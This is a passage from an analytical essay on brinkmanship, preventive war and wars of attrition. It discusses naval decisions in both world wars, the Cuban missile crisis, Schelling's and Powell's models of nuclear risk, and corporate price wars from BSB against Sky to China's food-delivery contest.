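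Japan's leaders probably made their worst mistake in hoping for a negotiated peace. Weisiger argues that preventive wars are unusually hard to end because the country attacked concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and that no agreement with it would last. The attack on Pearl Harbor gave Americans a strong reason to demand unconditional surrender. Wars that were both long and intense made up only 10 percent of the wars Weisiger studied but accounted for 86 percent of battle deaths.

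### The German fleet's last sortie

In October 1918, while Germany's new government was asking for an armistice, the naval command under Admiral Reinhard Scheer planned to send the High Seas Fleet against the larger British Grand Fleet. Destroyers would raid the coast of Flanders and the Thames estuary to draw the British into a battle off the Dutch coast. Scheer did not tell the chancellor about the plan.

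The planners did not expect the battle to win the war. The naval command described it as a matter of the navy's honor and existence. Adolf von Trotha, the fleet's chief of staff, wrote that an honorable battle, even a fight to the death, would give rise to a new German fleet. Some also hoped that a success would bring better armistice terms. The admirals therefore did care about the survival of the navy as an institution, which they thought could recover from losing its ships but not from surrendering them without a fight. They had little reason to save the ships, since the enemy was likely to demand them anyway.

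The sailors saw no reason to die for a future navy when peace was days away. On the night of 29 October, as the fleet gathered off Wilhelmshaven, men on several ships refused orders, and stokers on some battleships put out the boiler fires. Admiral Franz von Hipper, the fleet's commander, called off the operation. The authorities arrested hundreds of men and sent part of the fleet to Kiel, where the mutiny turned into a revolution. The Kaiser lost his throne on 9 November. The British interned most of the fleet at Scapa Flow in Scotland, where its own crews sank much of it in June 1919.

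The crews had no formal say, and refusing was dangerous, since the navy had executed two sailors after protests in the summer of 1917. By October 1918 the mutineers had better odds, because the government that might have punished them was close to collapse and thousands of men in the same anchorage wanted the same thing. Their refusal shows an unexpected way the control premise can fail, since the admirals could not carry out the gamble without the cooperation of the men who would have died in it.

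### The Yamato

The crew of the Japanese battleship Yamato had no such chance. On 6 April 1945 the ship left for Okinawa with a light cruiser, eight destroyers and almost no air cover. American troops had landed there five days earlier. Yamato's orders were to fight through to the island, run aground and fire on the invasion fleet until the Americans destroyed the battleship. The force's commander, Seiichi Ito, had attended the decisive conferences of 1941 as Nagano's deputy.

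Ito thought the mission was pointless and objected to it, according to postwar accounts. He gave way when the Combined Fleet's chief of staff told him that the Yamato was to set an example for a hundred million people prepared to die. Several of his captains also objected, but their superiors had already decided.

The navy may have sent the fleet to save face. Admiral Matome Ugaki wrote in his diary that the navy's chief of staff, Oikawa, had described planned air attacks to the emperor, who asked whether only aircraft would take part. Oikawa, who in 1941 had declined to say that the navy did not want war, answered that the navy would use its whole strength.

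American carrier aircraft sank the Yamato on 7 April, far from Okinawa. About 3,000 of its crew of roughly 3,300 died, including Ito. He had canceled the mission before the ship sank, which allowed the surviving destroyers to pick up men from the water and go home. Several accounts describe supply officers giving the Yamato more fuel than the orders allowed, so the popular story that it carried only enough for a one-way trip is doubtful.

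Before departure, officers had put some sick men and about fifty newly arrived cadets ashore, but nobody offered the rest of the crew a choice. They learned of the mission about a day before they sailed, faced severe punishment if they refused, and had no armistice to wait for. Many may have accepted the mission willingly, but the navy couldn't learn how many would have refused because it gave them no chance to do so.

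### Jellicoe at Jutland

In 1916 Admiral John Jellicoe, commander of the Grand Fleet, refused to take a risk that many of his countrymen wanted. The fleet protected Britain from invasion and kept up the blockade of Germany. Winston Churchill later wrote that Jellicoe was the only man on either side who could have lost the war in an afternoon.

In October 1914 Jellicoe told the Admiralty that he would not follow a German fleet that turned away from him, because he would suspect a trap of mines and submarines. The Admiralty approved. At Jutland, on the evening of 31 May 1916, Scheer's fleet turned away while its destroyers fired torpedoes at the British line. Jellicoe turned his battleships away too. None of those torpedoes hit, but he lost contact with the Germans, who escaped during the night. Britain lost 14 ships and about 6,100 men, and Germany lost 11 ships and about 2,550 men.

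A calculation shows why caution made sense. Suppose Britain had a 70 percent chance of winning the war if both fleets survived, 80 percent if it destroyed the German fleet, and 10 percent if it lost its own. A decisive battle could then raise its chance of winning the war by 10 points or lower it by 60. Jellicoe should have sought one only if his chance of winning the battle was above 60/70, or about 86 percent. He had more ships than Scheer, but three British battlecruisers had already blown up that afternoon, and smoke and mist kept him from seeing how many torpedoes were coming.

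Jellicoe's decision to turn away left the blockade in place, so the escape premise was true for him. The knowledge and control premises were also true, because he had thought through the danger in advance and could turn the fleet with a signal. His critics thought he had given up a victory that might have shortened the war. They were partly right, since destroying the German fleet would have freed many British destroyers to hunt submarines.

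Scheer was also careful that day, twice turning his outnumbered fleet away from the British line. Five weeks later he told the Kaiser that even a great victory at sea could not force Britain to make peace, and recommended using submarines instead. He ordered the fleet out to fight to the death only in 1918, when Germany was about to lose the ships anyway.

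## Brinkmanship: raising a shared risk to make the other side yield

Jellicoe avoided a risk because he feared what it could do to his own side. In brinkmanship, which governments sometimes use, one side deliberately creates a risk to both in order to frighten the other into yielding. This works only if the opponent wants to survive.

Most of the theory comes from the early nuclear age. In the 1950s, strategists expected that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon each be able to destroy the other even after being struck first. A threat to start a nuclear war would then be a threat of suicide, and an opponent would have good reason not to believe it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) noted that threats in general have this weakness, because carrying one out usually hurts whoever made it. But the two governments still had disputes,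 and each wanted a way to put pressure on the other.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how to make a threat of shared disaster believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined two people in a boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. If he instead rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. He only has to decide to run a small risk of drowning them both, which a sane person might well do.

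In an international crisis, the risk comes from false alarms, misunderstandings, panic and subordinates who use their authority in ways nobody planned. Leaders can't fully control these, and their opponents know it. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom. Someone who steps onto it may slip however hard they try to stay up, and would drag down an opponent tied to the same rope.

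A bluff differs from brinkmanship because the person bluffing can still choose not to act. If a government says it might retaliate for an invasion, its opponent can guess that it won't want to when the time comes. But the danger is real, whatever the government would prefer, if its troops are so close to the fighting that it may be unable to stay out. An opponent who calls a bluff also finds out that it was one, while an opponent who defies a real risk and survives learns little about how large the risk was.

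Brinkmanship also differs from the ordinary game of chicken, in which the cars collide only if both drivers choose to keep going. On Schelling's slope, both sides can fall while they still intend to back away.

For brinkmanship to work, the risk must be small enough that the side making the threat will take it and the other side has time to comply. Schelling described a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at 60, the driver would never reach 60 and the hitchhiker would know it. The threat works only because at some speeds a skid is possible but not certain. Too large a risk also defeats its purpose, because disaster may strike before the opponent has had time to comply. If complying takes a week, a 0.1 percent daily risk of disaster adds up to about 0.7 percent,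 while a 5 percent daily risk adds up to about 30 percent.

Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to stop an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellent threats, which are meant to make an opponent act. A car parked across a road deters because the other driver would have to choose to hit it. Making the parked car move is harder, because the threatener often has to start the punishment and keep it going until the other side acts. When the punishment would destroy both sides, the threatener can impose only a small risk of it. That risk ends, or at least shrinks, when one side yields, whereas a race toward a dangerous technology can continue after one competitor drops out.

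### How much risk a state will accept

Suppose a state gains 10 if it holds firm and its opponent yields, gets nothing if it yields itself, and loses 100 in a war. If the opponent is certain to yield unless war breaks out, a state that runs a risk r of war has an expected payoff of 10(1 − r) − 100r. This is better than yielding as long as r is below 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this limit the state's resolve. In general it equals (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the gain from prevailing, s the loss from yielding and d the loss from disaster.

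| Gain from prevailing | Cost of yielding | Cost of war | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18.2% |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 54.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

War is by far the worst outcome in most of these rows, so the stake premise is true, yet the state still accepts some risk of war. If war were ten times as bad, the state would still accept a 2 percent risk, down from 18 percent. A state that finds yielding humiliating will accept much more risk than one that loses little by yielding.

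These figures are upper limits, because no state can be sure that its opponent will yield. Robert Powell, a political scientist, built several models of crises in which neither side knows how far the other will go. In the earliest, from *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) and *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988), the two sides take turns, and each can give way or raise the risk.

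A simple example shows how such a crisis can grow. Suppose each step adds a 2 percent risk of war, and a state with the payoffs in the table's first row thinks there is an even chance that its opponent will yield in reply. The risk of war lowers the state's expected payoff by 2, and the chance that the opponent yields raises it by 0.98 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.9. The opponent might answer with a step of its own, which lowers the first state's expected payoff by about 1 more, but the first step is still worth taking. The opponent may reason the same way. After five steps the combined risk is 9.6 percent, more than either side would have accepted at the start in return for certain victory. Neither has miscalculated, because a state deciding whether to take the next step has no reason to count the risks it has already survived.

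Both sides should also learn from each refusal to yield, because it makes the opponent look more determined. In this example, a state should stop once it thinks the chance that the opponent will yield is below about a third. Disaster can still happen before either side stops.

Powell's 2003 model is simpler. Each state decides how much risk it will let build up before it quits, much as a bidder in an auction sets a maximum price. The state with the higher limit wins, but both run the risk set by the lower limit. If everyone knows which state is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at once, so crises occur only when there is uncertainty about resolve. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, but twenty such crises would add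 up to a 26 percent chance of disaster.

Powell found in 1988 that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable, and that the more resolute state may not win. Stability could fall, for example, if a state has been avoiding confrontation because it overrates its opponent, since correcting the mistake would give it a reason to push.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the crisis as a game of chicken played over time. The model suits the crisis well because either side could have backed down on any day.

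A blockade could not remove missiles that were already in Cuba. Bombing them would have put more pressure on the Soviet Union but made a wider war more likely. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds this trade-off between power and risk to the theory, whose earlier models largely ignored military strength. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state handles the trade-off best if it has a limited conventional option that can succeed without crossing the escalation threshold it wants to avoid. The blockade only partly met this standard because, although it stayed limited, its success depended on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, fearing what might come next.

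The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, concluded that leading officials in the Kennedy administration believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used that risk to limit Soviet options. They did so reluctantly, and Powell points out that leaders don't have to be bold to engage in brinkmanship. They only have to dislike backing down even more than they dislike continuing the crisis for another day.

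Khrushchev also understood the danger. On 26 October, he wrote in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962) that only "lunatics or suicides" would start such a war, an argument from self-preservation. But he also compared the crisis to a knotted rope that both men were pulling, until "even he who tied it will not have the strength to untie it." At that point, wanting to live would not help them avoid war.

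Estimates of the risk differ widely. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, reported that the president had put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later put the risk of nuclear escalation at perhaps 1 in 100. The two estimates partly concern different events, since a war could have begun without nuclear weapons. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the higher range to historians judging in hindsight, but it comes from Sorensen's report of Kennedy's own impression.

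Powell's formula suggests that the higher odds are hard to reconcile with a careful decision. A state that gains 10 by prevailing and loses 10 by yielding should accept a one-in-three risk of war only if it counts war as a loss of 50 or less, at most five times as bad as yielding. If the risk were 1 in 100, war could be almost 200 times as bad as yielding. The Gazette's estimate for deaths in such a war is 100 million. Perhaps Kennedy's figure expressed how frightened he had been. Or perhaps he thought that yielding over Cuba would lead to a war over Berlin, in which case he doubted the premise that yielding would avoid war.

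### The accidents of 27 October

The most dangerous day was 27 October. That night a Soviet submarine, B-59, had to surface among American warships to charge its batteries. It was one of four submarines sent toward Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns aboard them. According to Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was on B-59, American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired more than 300 cannon shells.

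Several former submariners said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, then called for the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun and ordered an urgent dive, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway (National Security Archive, 2022). In Ketov's account, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down before his order reached the torpedo officer.

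The details are uncertain. Ketov was not on B-59. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) contains the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who was aboard. In Orlov's version, Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was submerged, then decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and a political officer. Arkhipov's one public account, in 1997, doesn't mention his own part. The commanders' report of December 1962 omits the incident, though they had good reason to hide it. Savitsky probably considered using the torpedo, but it is much less clear how close he came.

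Earlier that day a missile had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had ordered his gunners to start firing on American reconnaissance planes, according to the Center for Free Cuba's *Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022). But the missile was Soviet, and Soviet officers had fired it without permission from Moscow. Khrushchev either didn't know this or preferred to blame the Cubans. *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev* (Castro, 1962) quotes Khrushchev's complaint: "Yesterday you shot down one such plane." Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb the missile site responsible if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy chose to wait.

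A second U-2, sent to sample the air near the North Pole, lost its way and crossed into the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went up to protect it. The next day, Khrushchev told Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a bomber.

Some of the danger was deliberate. Kennedy chose the blockade, and he and his advisers had discussed the Navy's procedure for signaling submarines with practice depth charges. Moscow had chosen to put nuclear torpedoes on the submarines. Nobody in either capital chose Savitsky's panic, the shot at Anderson's plane or the navigation error. Schelling's theory relies on accidents like these, but a risk can make a leader yield only if the leader knows about it. The loss of Anderson's plane showed both leaders that they were losing control. The Americans didn't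 know what had happened aboard B-59, so that incident endangered both sides without putting any pressure on Kennedy to yield.

### Castro's letter and the settlement

Schelling listed taking on headstrong allies among the ways to make a crisis feel out of control, and Khrushchev had such an ally in Castro. In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, dated 26 October, Castro told Khrushchev to expect an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely from the air. If the Americans invaded instead, Castro wrote, that would be the moment to "eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution.

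In the letter, Castro wanted a nuclear strike only if the Americans invaded, but he wanted it before they had used any nuclear weapons. Center for a Free Cuba calls the letter a request for a nuclear first strike, while the headline of Deseret News' *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S* (1990) says the opposite. His words don't fully support either description. Khrushchev took the letter as a proposal to strike first and replied that this would start a "world thermonuclear war" (UPI (1990)). Castro almost certainly understood that Cuba would not survive such a war. Since an invasion would have ended his government anyway, he may have felt he had little left to protect.

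The two leaders stepped back on terms that made it easier for both to yield. On 26 October, Khrushchev had suggested that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would not be needed there. On 28 October, he agreed to remove the missiles in return for that promise. Kennedy's brother Robert had also told the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles would leave Turkey. Khrushchev could present the result as a guarantee for Cuba, as he did in *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (Khrushchev, 1962), and Kennedy could present it as a victory because the Turkish part was secret.

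Powell's formula shows why such terms matter. Cutting what a state loses by yielding from 10 to 0 halves the risk it will run, from 18 to 9 percent. The danger didn't end at once, though. On 17 November, the director of the CIA warned Kennedy that several kinds of short-range Soviet missile were still in Cuba (Coleman, *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*).

### Waltz and Sagan on whether fear is enough

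Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, applied the self-preservation argument to states. He held that nuclear weapons make leaders careful because the consequences of a mistake are so obvious. Before a conventional war, a government can persuade itself that it will win quickly and with few losses, as Japan's planners did about the first phase in 1941. Nobody can believe that about a nuclear exchange, so even a small chance of one is enough to restrain a government. Waltz concluded that war might become rarer if more states had nuclear weapons.

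Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their 1995 book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, objected that states don't act like a single careful decision-maker. Military organizations have their own routines and interests, and they may hide mistakes from the leaders who are supposed to correct them. Sagan had earlier searched American records for near-accidents. On 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway before an officer stopped them.

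The missile crisis offers some evidence for both views. Kennedy did not retaliate for Anderson's death, and Khrushchev rejected Castro's advice, as Waltz would expect of frightened leaders. Savitsky and the Soviet missile crew fit Sagan's view better, because leaders' caution does not protect against subordinates who act without asking them. In terms of the self-preservation argument, Waltz relied on the knowledge and stake premises, and Sagan doubted the control premise.

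Sagan called Waltz's view rational deterrence theory, and Powell objects to the label. In Powell's models, deterrence can fail even when each state is a single rational actor, because each may push on, believing the other will quit. Waltz could therefore be wrong even if Sagan's worries about organizations were exaggerated. Brinkmanship also depends on the same failures of control that make it dangerous, which connects Sagan's argument awkwardly to Schelling's. If leaders had perfect control of their forces, nobody could make a threat that leaves something to chance.

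The absence of nuclear war so far can't settle the debate. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the odds of avoiding one for the following 77 years would have been about 46 percent, compared with about 93 percent if the yearly chance had been 0.1 percent. The peace so far is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Richard Betts, another scholar whom Powell quotes, adds that confidence in deterrence rests largely on the years after 1962, when the superpowers had already learned each other's limits in Berlin and Cuba. New nuclear rivals would not have that knowledge at the start.

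### Do nuclear threats work?

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent threats backed by military force between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. If brinkmanship works, nuclear states should have succeeded more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that using them to punish an opponent would have severe consequences for the user, so they may help a state defend what it has without helping it take anything new.

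The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* reports the same researchers' later count of 210 threats. Nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent. Even when their targets had no nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16 percent of the time. But the nuclear states had just 10 successes overall, which implies about 50 attempts, so six more successes would have closed the gap with other states. The figures are good evidence against a large nuclear advantage, but weak evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

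Most of these cases also weren't direct nuclear threats. *Standoffs*, a chapter by Sechser and Fuhrmann, notes that states have rarely mentioned nuclear weapons explicitly when making such demands. The data therefore test whether having nuclear weapons helps, a broader question than whether deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war helps.

Matthew Kroenig found in the same journal issue that states with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win crises, a more favorable result than Sechser and Fuhrmann's. CNAS (2014), a think tank, presents the two results together. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig called the pattern "strong and unambiguous" and said that it also held among nuclear states alone. He counted the outcomes of crises, while Sechser and Fuhrmann counted the success of demands.

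Success rates can mislead because strong states may demand more. In an example from another post on Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 percent of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both succeed half the time. On average, the strong states get 45 percent and the weak ones 15 percent.

Powell's models suggest that if the weaker side gives way before a crisis starts whenever the balance of resolve is clear, most crises that do occur will be close contests, and nuclear weapons will seem to make little difference. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, base their argument on this kind of selection. They expect a large nuclear advantage to help when a threat takes the target by surprise, but expect mixed, unpredictable results when both sides could have stayed out. An earlier draft, Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling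 with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellent threats at 30 percent. If that rate is typical, a government that steps onto Schelling's slope to force a concession should expect to take the risk and fail more than twice as often as it succeeds.

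## Price wars that can ruin every competitor

Firms in a price war lose money every month until one of them gives up, whereas governments in a nuclear crisis run a small risk of one sudden disaster. Economists call a contest like the price war a war of attrition, in which each side takes losses to stay in and the last one left wins the prize. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) lists animal fights, strikes and competition between technical standards among the situations that researchers have modeled this way. For firms, the prize is often a market that only one of them can serve at a profit.

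### How long the fight lasts

Suppose two firms each lose c a month while both stay, and the survivor wins a market worth V. If the rival quits at a rate of λ a month, a firm that stays gains λV a month on average and loses c. It should stay if λV is larger than c and leave if it is smaller. When λ = c/V, staying and leaving are equally good. If both firms quit at that rate, neither can gain by changing its own plan, so this is an equilibrium.

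The chance per month that one firm or the other quits is then 2c/V, so the fight lasts V/(2c) months on average. Together the firms lose 2c a month, so their combined losses average V, the full value of the prize.

For example, suppose two firms each lose £10 million a month fighting over a market worth £240 million. Each quits at a rate of 1/24, or about 4 percent, a month, so the fight lasts a year on average. Each firm expects to lose £120 million and has an even chance of winning £240 million, so on average it gains nothing by entering. If the monthly losses doubled, the fight would last half as long on average and cost the same. The fight also has a 13.5 percent chance (e^−2) of lasting more than two years. By then even the winner has lost more than the market is worth, and two firms that started with £240 million each would both be broke.

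Yet a firm can stay month after month without ever making a mistake. If it has already lost £200 million, it can't recover that by leaving. It can only decide whether to spend about £10 million more for a 1 in 24 chance that the rival quits and leaves it a market worth £240 million. That is a fair bet, as it was on the first day, so both firms can reason correctly every month and still lose the market's full value between them.

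In other equilibria, one firm leaves at once because everybody expects it to. A firm can therefore gain a lot by convincing its rival that it will never quit, which is one reason to announce an enormous budget.

When the firms differ, the basic model strangely predicts that the one with the heavier losses will usually win. Each firm has to quit at a rate that leaves its rival indifferent between staying and quitting, so that rate depends on the rival's losses. If one firm loses 10 a month and the other 20, the first quits at a rate of 20/240 and the second at 10/240, so the second wins two fights out of three. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, made the model more realistic by assuming that each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. The firm with the higher costs then leaves first. The longer a rival stays, the lower its costs probably are, so each firm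 becomes more pessimistic about winning as the fight goes on.

In *Estimating a War of Attrition* (2013), Takahashi adapted this model to American cinemas in the 1950s, when television was taking their audiences. Each owner had a reason to stay open because a competitor might close first. This waiting delayed closures by 2.7 years on average, according to a survey that describes the study, *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). So firms seem to wait for competitors to quit even when they can all see that their industry is declining.

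### Rich backers and shrinking markets

The basic model also assumes that neither firm runs out of money. In 1966 the economist Lester Telser analyzed a price war between a firm with more money and one with less. If everybody knows that one firm can cover its losses for 24 months and the other for only 12, the poorer firm can't win by waiting, so it should leave at once.

Predatory pricing is a price cut that is profitable only because it drives out or disciplines a rival. In the simple theory, a richer firm cuts prices because it can outlast a poorer one. *Predatory Pricing* (Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, 1999) explains why economists gave up that theory. If the poorer firm has a sound business, investors can profit by lending it enough to survive, so the richer firm has no reason to start the price war.

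*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why investors might not fund a firm through a price war. Investors often can't tell whether poor results come from a price war or from bad management, so they discourage bad management by threatening to cut off funding if results are poor. A rival can exploit that threat by cutting its prices to make the firm's results poor. Suppose a price cut costs the rival 20 and raises the firm's chance of a bad year from 30 to 80 percent. If investors always pull out after a bad year, and the firm's exit is worth 60 to the rival, the price cut gains the rival 0.5 × 60 = 30 on average, which is more than it costs. If investors pulled out after only half of bad years, the gain would be 15, which is less than the cost, but managers would have less to fear from doing badly. The best contract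 is a compromise between deterring rivals and disciplining managers.

Shipping companies in the China trade tried to drive out a newcomer by sending ships to Hankow, some of them empty, to underbid it. The judge Lord Esher said that if such rates had continued, "they themselves could not carry on the trade". The companies accepted losses that would eventually have ruined them, but they could raise their rates again whenever they liked.

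Researchers disagree about how common predatory pricing is. Roland Koller studied 23 American court cases with informative records and found that firms had attempted it in seven and succeeded in four. A later study by Richard Zerbe and Donald Cooper found it in 27 of 40 cases. Bolton and colleagues, who want courts to take such claims more seriously, think both counts are probably too low, because strong cases tend to settle and some victims sell out without suing. That's plausible, but lawsuits are also a poor sample of price wars, since a price cut that does little harm is unlikely to end up in court.

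Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) found in *Exit* that when two firms in a shrinking market have the same unit costs, the smaller one can hold out longer. Suppose each firm has to run at full capacity or close. As demand falls, the larger firm could make a profit alone for five more years, and the smaller one, which needs fewer customers, for ten. Both know that the larger firm will have to leave within five years, so near the end of that time the smaller firm will certainly wait. The larger firm therefore has no reason to lose money by staying in the fifth year. If it is going to leave by the fifth year, it has no reason to lose money in the fourth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. It should therefore leave as soon as the two can no longer both make money.

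A cost advantage from size can reverse this result, but in Ghemawat and Nalebuff's examples the advantage had to be surprisingly large. Real firms can also close only some of their plants. In data on thirty declining chemical products, small firms were more likely to leave altogether, while large firms cut more than their share of capacity.

### The dollar auction and escalation of commitment

Managers may also stay in a price war for bad reasons. One is escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep putting money or effort into a failing course of action. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists proposed causes including the money already spent, a feeling that the project is nearly finished, and personal responsibility for starting it.

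None of these matters in the basic model, where a firm considers only the next month's cost and possible gain. Suppose the market in the example turns out to be worth £60 million instead of £240 million, but the rival is no more likely to quit than before. Staying another month still costs about £10 million, but the expected gain is now only £2.5 million, so the firm should leave. A chief executive who stays because leaving would mean the £150 million already spent was wasted is escalating.

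The economist Martin Shubik described a party game in 1971 that shows how the temptation arises. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose one player has bid 95 cents and another a dollar. The first loses 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05, and the other player then faces much the same choice. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) recounts his advice to play it with a large crowd in high spirits, because people start to calculate only after at least two bids. If players know each other's budgets and think ahead, one of them can prevent a bidding war by opening with a bid that makes it pointless for the other to compete.

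In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 people played a similar auction for a prize of 100 points. Each played 30 rounds against another person or an AI program. Bids rose in steps of 5, and both players paid their final bids. The median pair's closing price averaged 50. The loser of a round that closes at 50 pays at most 45, so a typical pair together spent no more than about the value of the prize. But 14 percent of pairs averaged more than 100, and almost 4 percent averaged 200 or more.

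The incentive to avoid losing an earlier bid doesn't fully explain these prices, because more than half of what the typical player added to the price came from raising their own bid when they were already ahead. Some players may have hoped to intimidate their opponents, and others may have got carried away. Prices fell over the 30 rounds, so experience seems to help. Some human pairs reached a truce and took turns winning at low prices, but both players finished with a profit in only 15 percent of human pairs.

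*Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) describes another experiment, in which pairs of players watched a clock while their costs mounted, and whoever stopped the clock lost. Players knew their own cost per second but not their opponent's. With a prize of 100 and costs between 2.2 and 4.4 a second, the equilibrium formula predicts that a player with a cost of 3.3 will hold out for about 18 seconds and one with a cost of 4 for about 5 seconds. On the whole, players gave up sooner than the formula predicted. Dislike of risk may be part of the reason, because theory predicts shorter fights between players who dislike risk.

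A price war resembles the clock more than the dollar auction, because the winner stops losing money as soon as the loser quits. The dollar auction therefore probably exaggerates how easily firms get trapped. But executives are spending shareholders' money and may lose their jobs if they concede, so they have reasons to keep fighting that the players in these experiments didn't have.

### Sky against British Satellite Broadcasting

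British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB) and Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television fought over British satellite television from 1988 to 1990. BSB, founded by a group of media companies in 1986, held the official license and was preparing its own satellites. In June 1988 Murdoch announced that he would broadcast to Britain too, using a Luxembourg company's satellite that needed no British license. Sky began on 5 February 1989. BSB had trouble getting its receivers ready and did not start until 25 March 1990. Each service needed its own equipment, and few households were likely to buy both.

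The companies bid against each other for Hollywood films and spent heavily to get dishes onto roofs. Estimates of their losses vary, but by the autumn of 1990 Sky was probably losing about £2 million a week and BSB several times as much. Both had rich backers, though Sky's parent, Murdoch's News Corporation, was struggling with debts of more than $7 billion and needed its banks to renew their loans. A longer fight could have brought down News Corporation as well as BSB.

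Sky and BSB merged on 2 November 1990 to form British Sky Broadcasting. Each side's owners got half of the new company, but Sky's managers ran it and soon abandoned BSB's satellites. The merged company made an operating profit within two years, and its shares were on the stock market by the end of 1994. BSB disappeared as an independent company, but its shareholders kept half of a business that became very valuable.

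Stopping was harder for BSB than for Sky. BSB had committed money to satellites and film rights before it knew how strong the competition would be, and it couldn't recover most of that money by closing. Its heavy losses didn't make it quit sooner, because the decision depended on what it might still gain by continuing to lose money. The company with the higher costs eventually gave way, as Fudenberg and Tirole's model predicts, though a single case is only weak evidence for the model.

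### China's food-delivery war

In February 2025 the online retailer JD.com entered China's food-delivery market, which Meituan led. JD's founder, Richard Liu, had told Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, of the plan over dinner. *外卖大战打了一年半，三家都说自己在好转* (彻诺, 2026) describes the subsidies that followed, including a 50-billion-yuan spending plan. The e-commerce company Alibaba also fought for the market. The industry spent more than 200 billion yuan on the price war, according to *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (每经网, 2026).

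Before the price war, Meituan's core local business, which includes food delivery, earned an operating profit of 13.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025. Two quarters later it lost 14.1 billion. The table shows later results, based on 彻诺's article and 中财网's *外卖即时零售盈利修复启动 美团阿里京东同步减亏* (2026). JD does not report delivery separately, so its figures include other new businesses, and the last one is calculated from a reported 38.7 percent fall in the loss.

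| Operating profit or loss, billions of yuan | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan, core local business | −14.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| JD, new businesses | −15.7 | −9.9 | −9.6 |

Meituan had more to lose each month than the newcomers because it gave up its old profits as well as paying for subsidies. Its quarterly profit fell by 27.6 billion yuan between the first and third quarters of 2025, a drop equal to about two quarters of its earlier profit. JD could also hope to profit outside food delivery, so its prize, in the model's terms, was larger than the delivery market itself. Liu said in June 2025 that he could accept never making money on meals as long as the supply chain behind them did.

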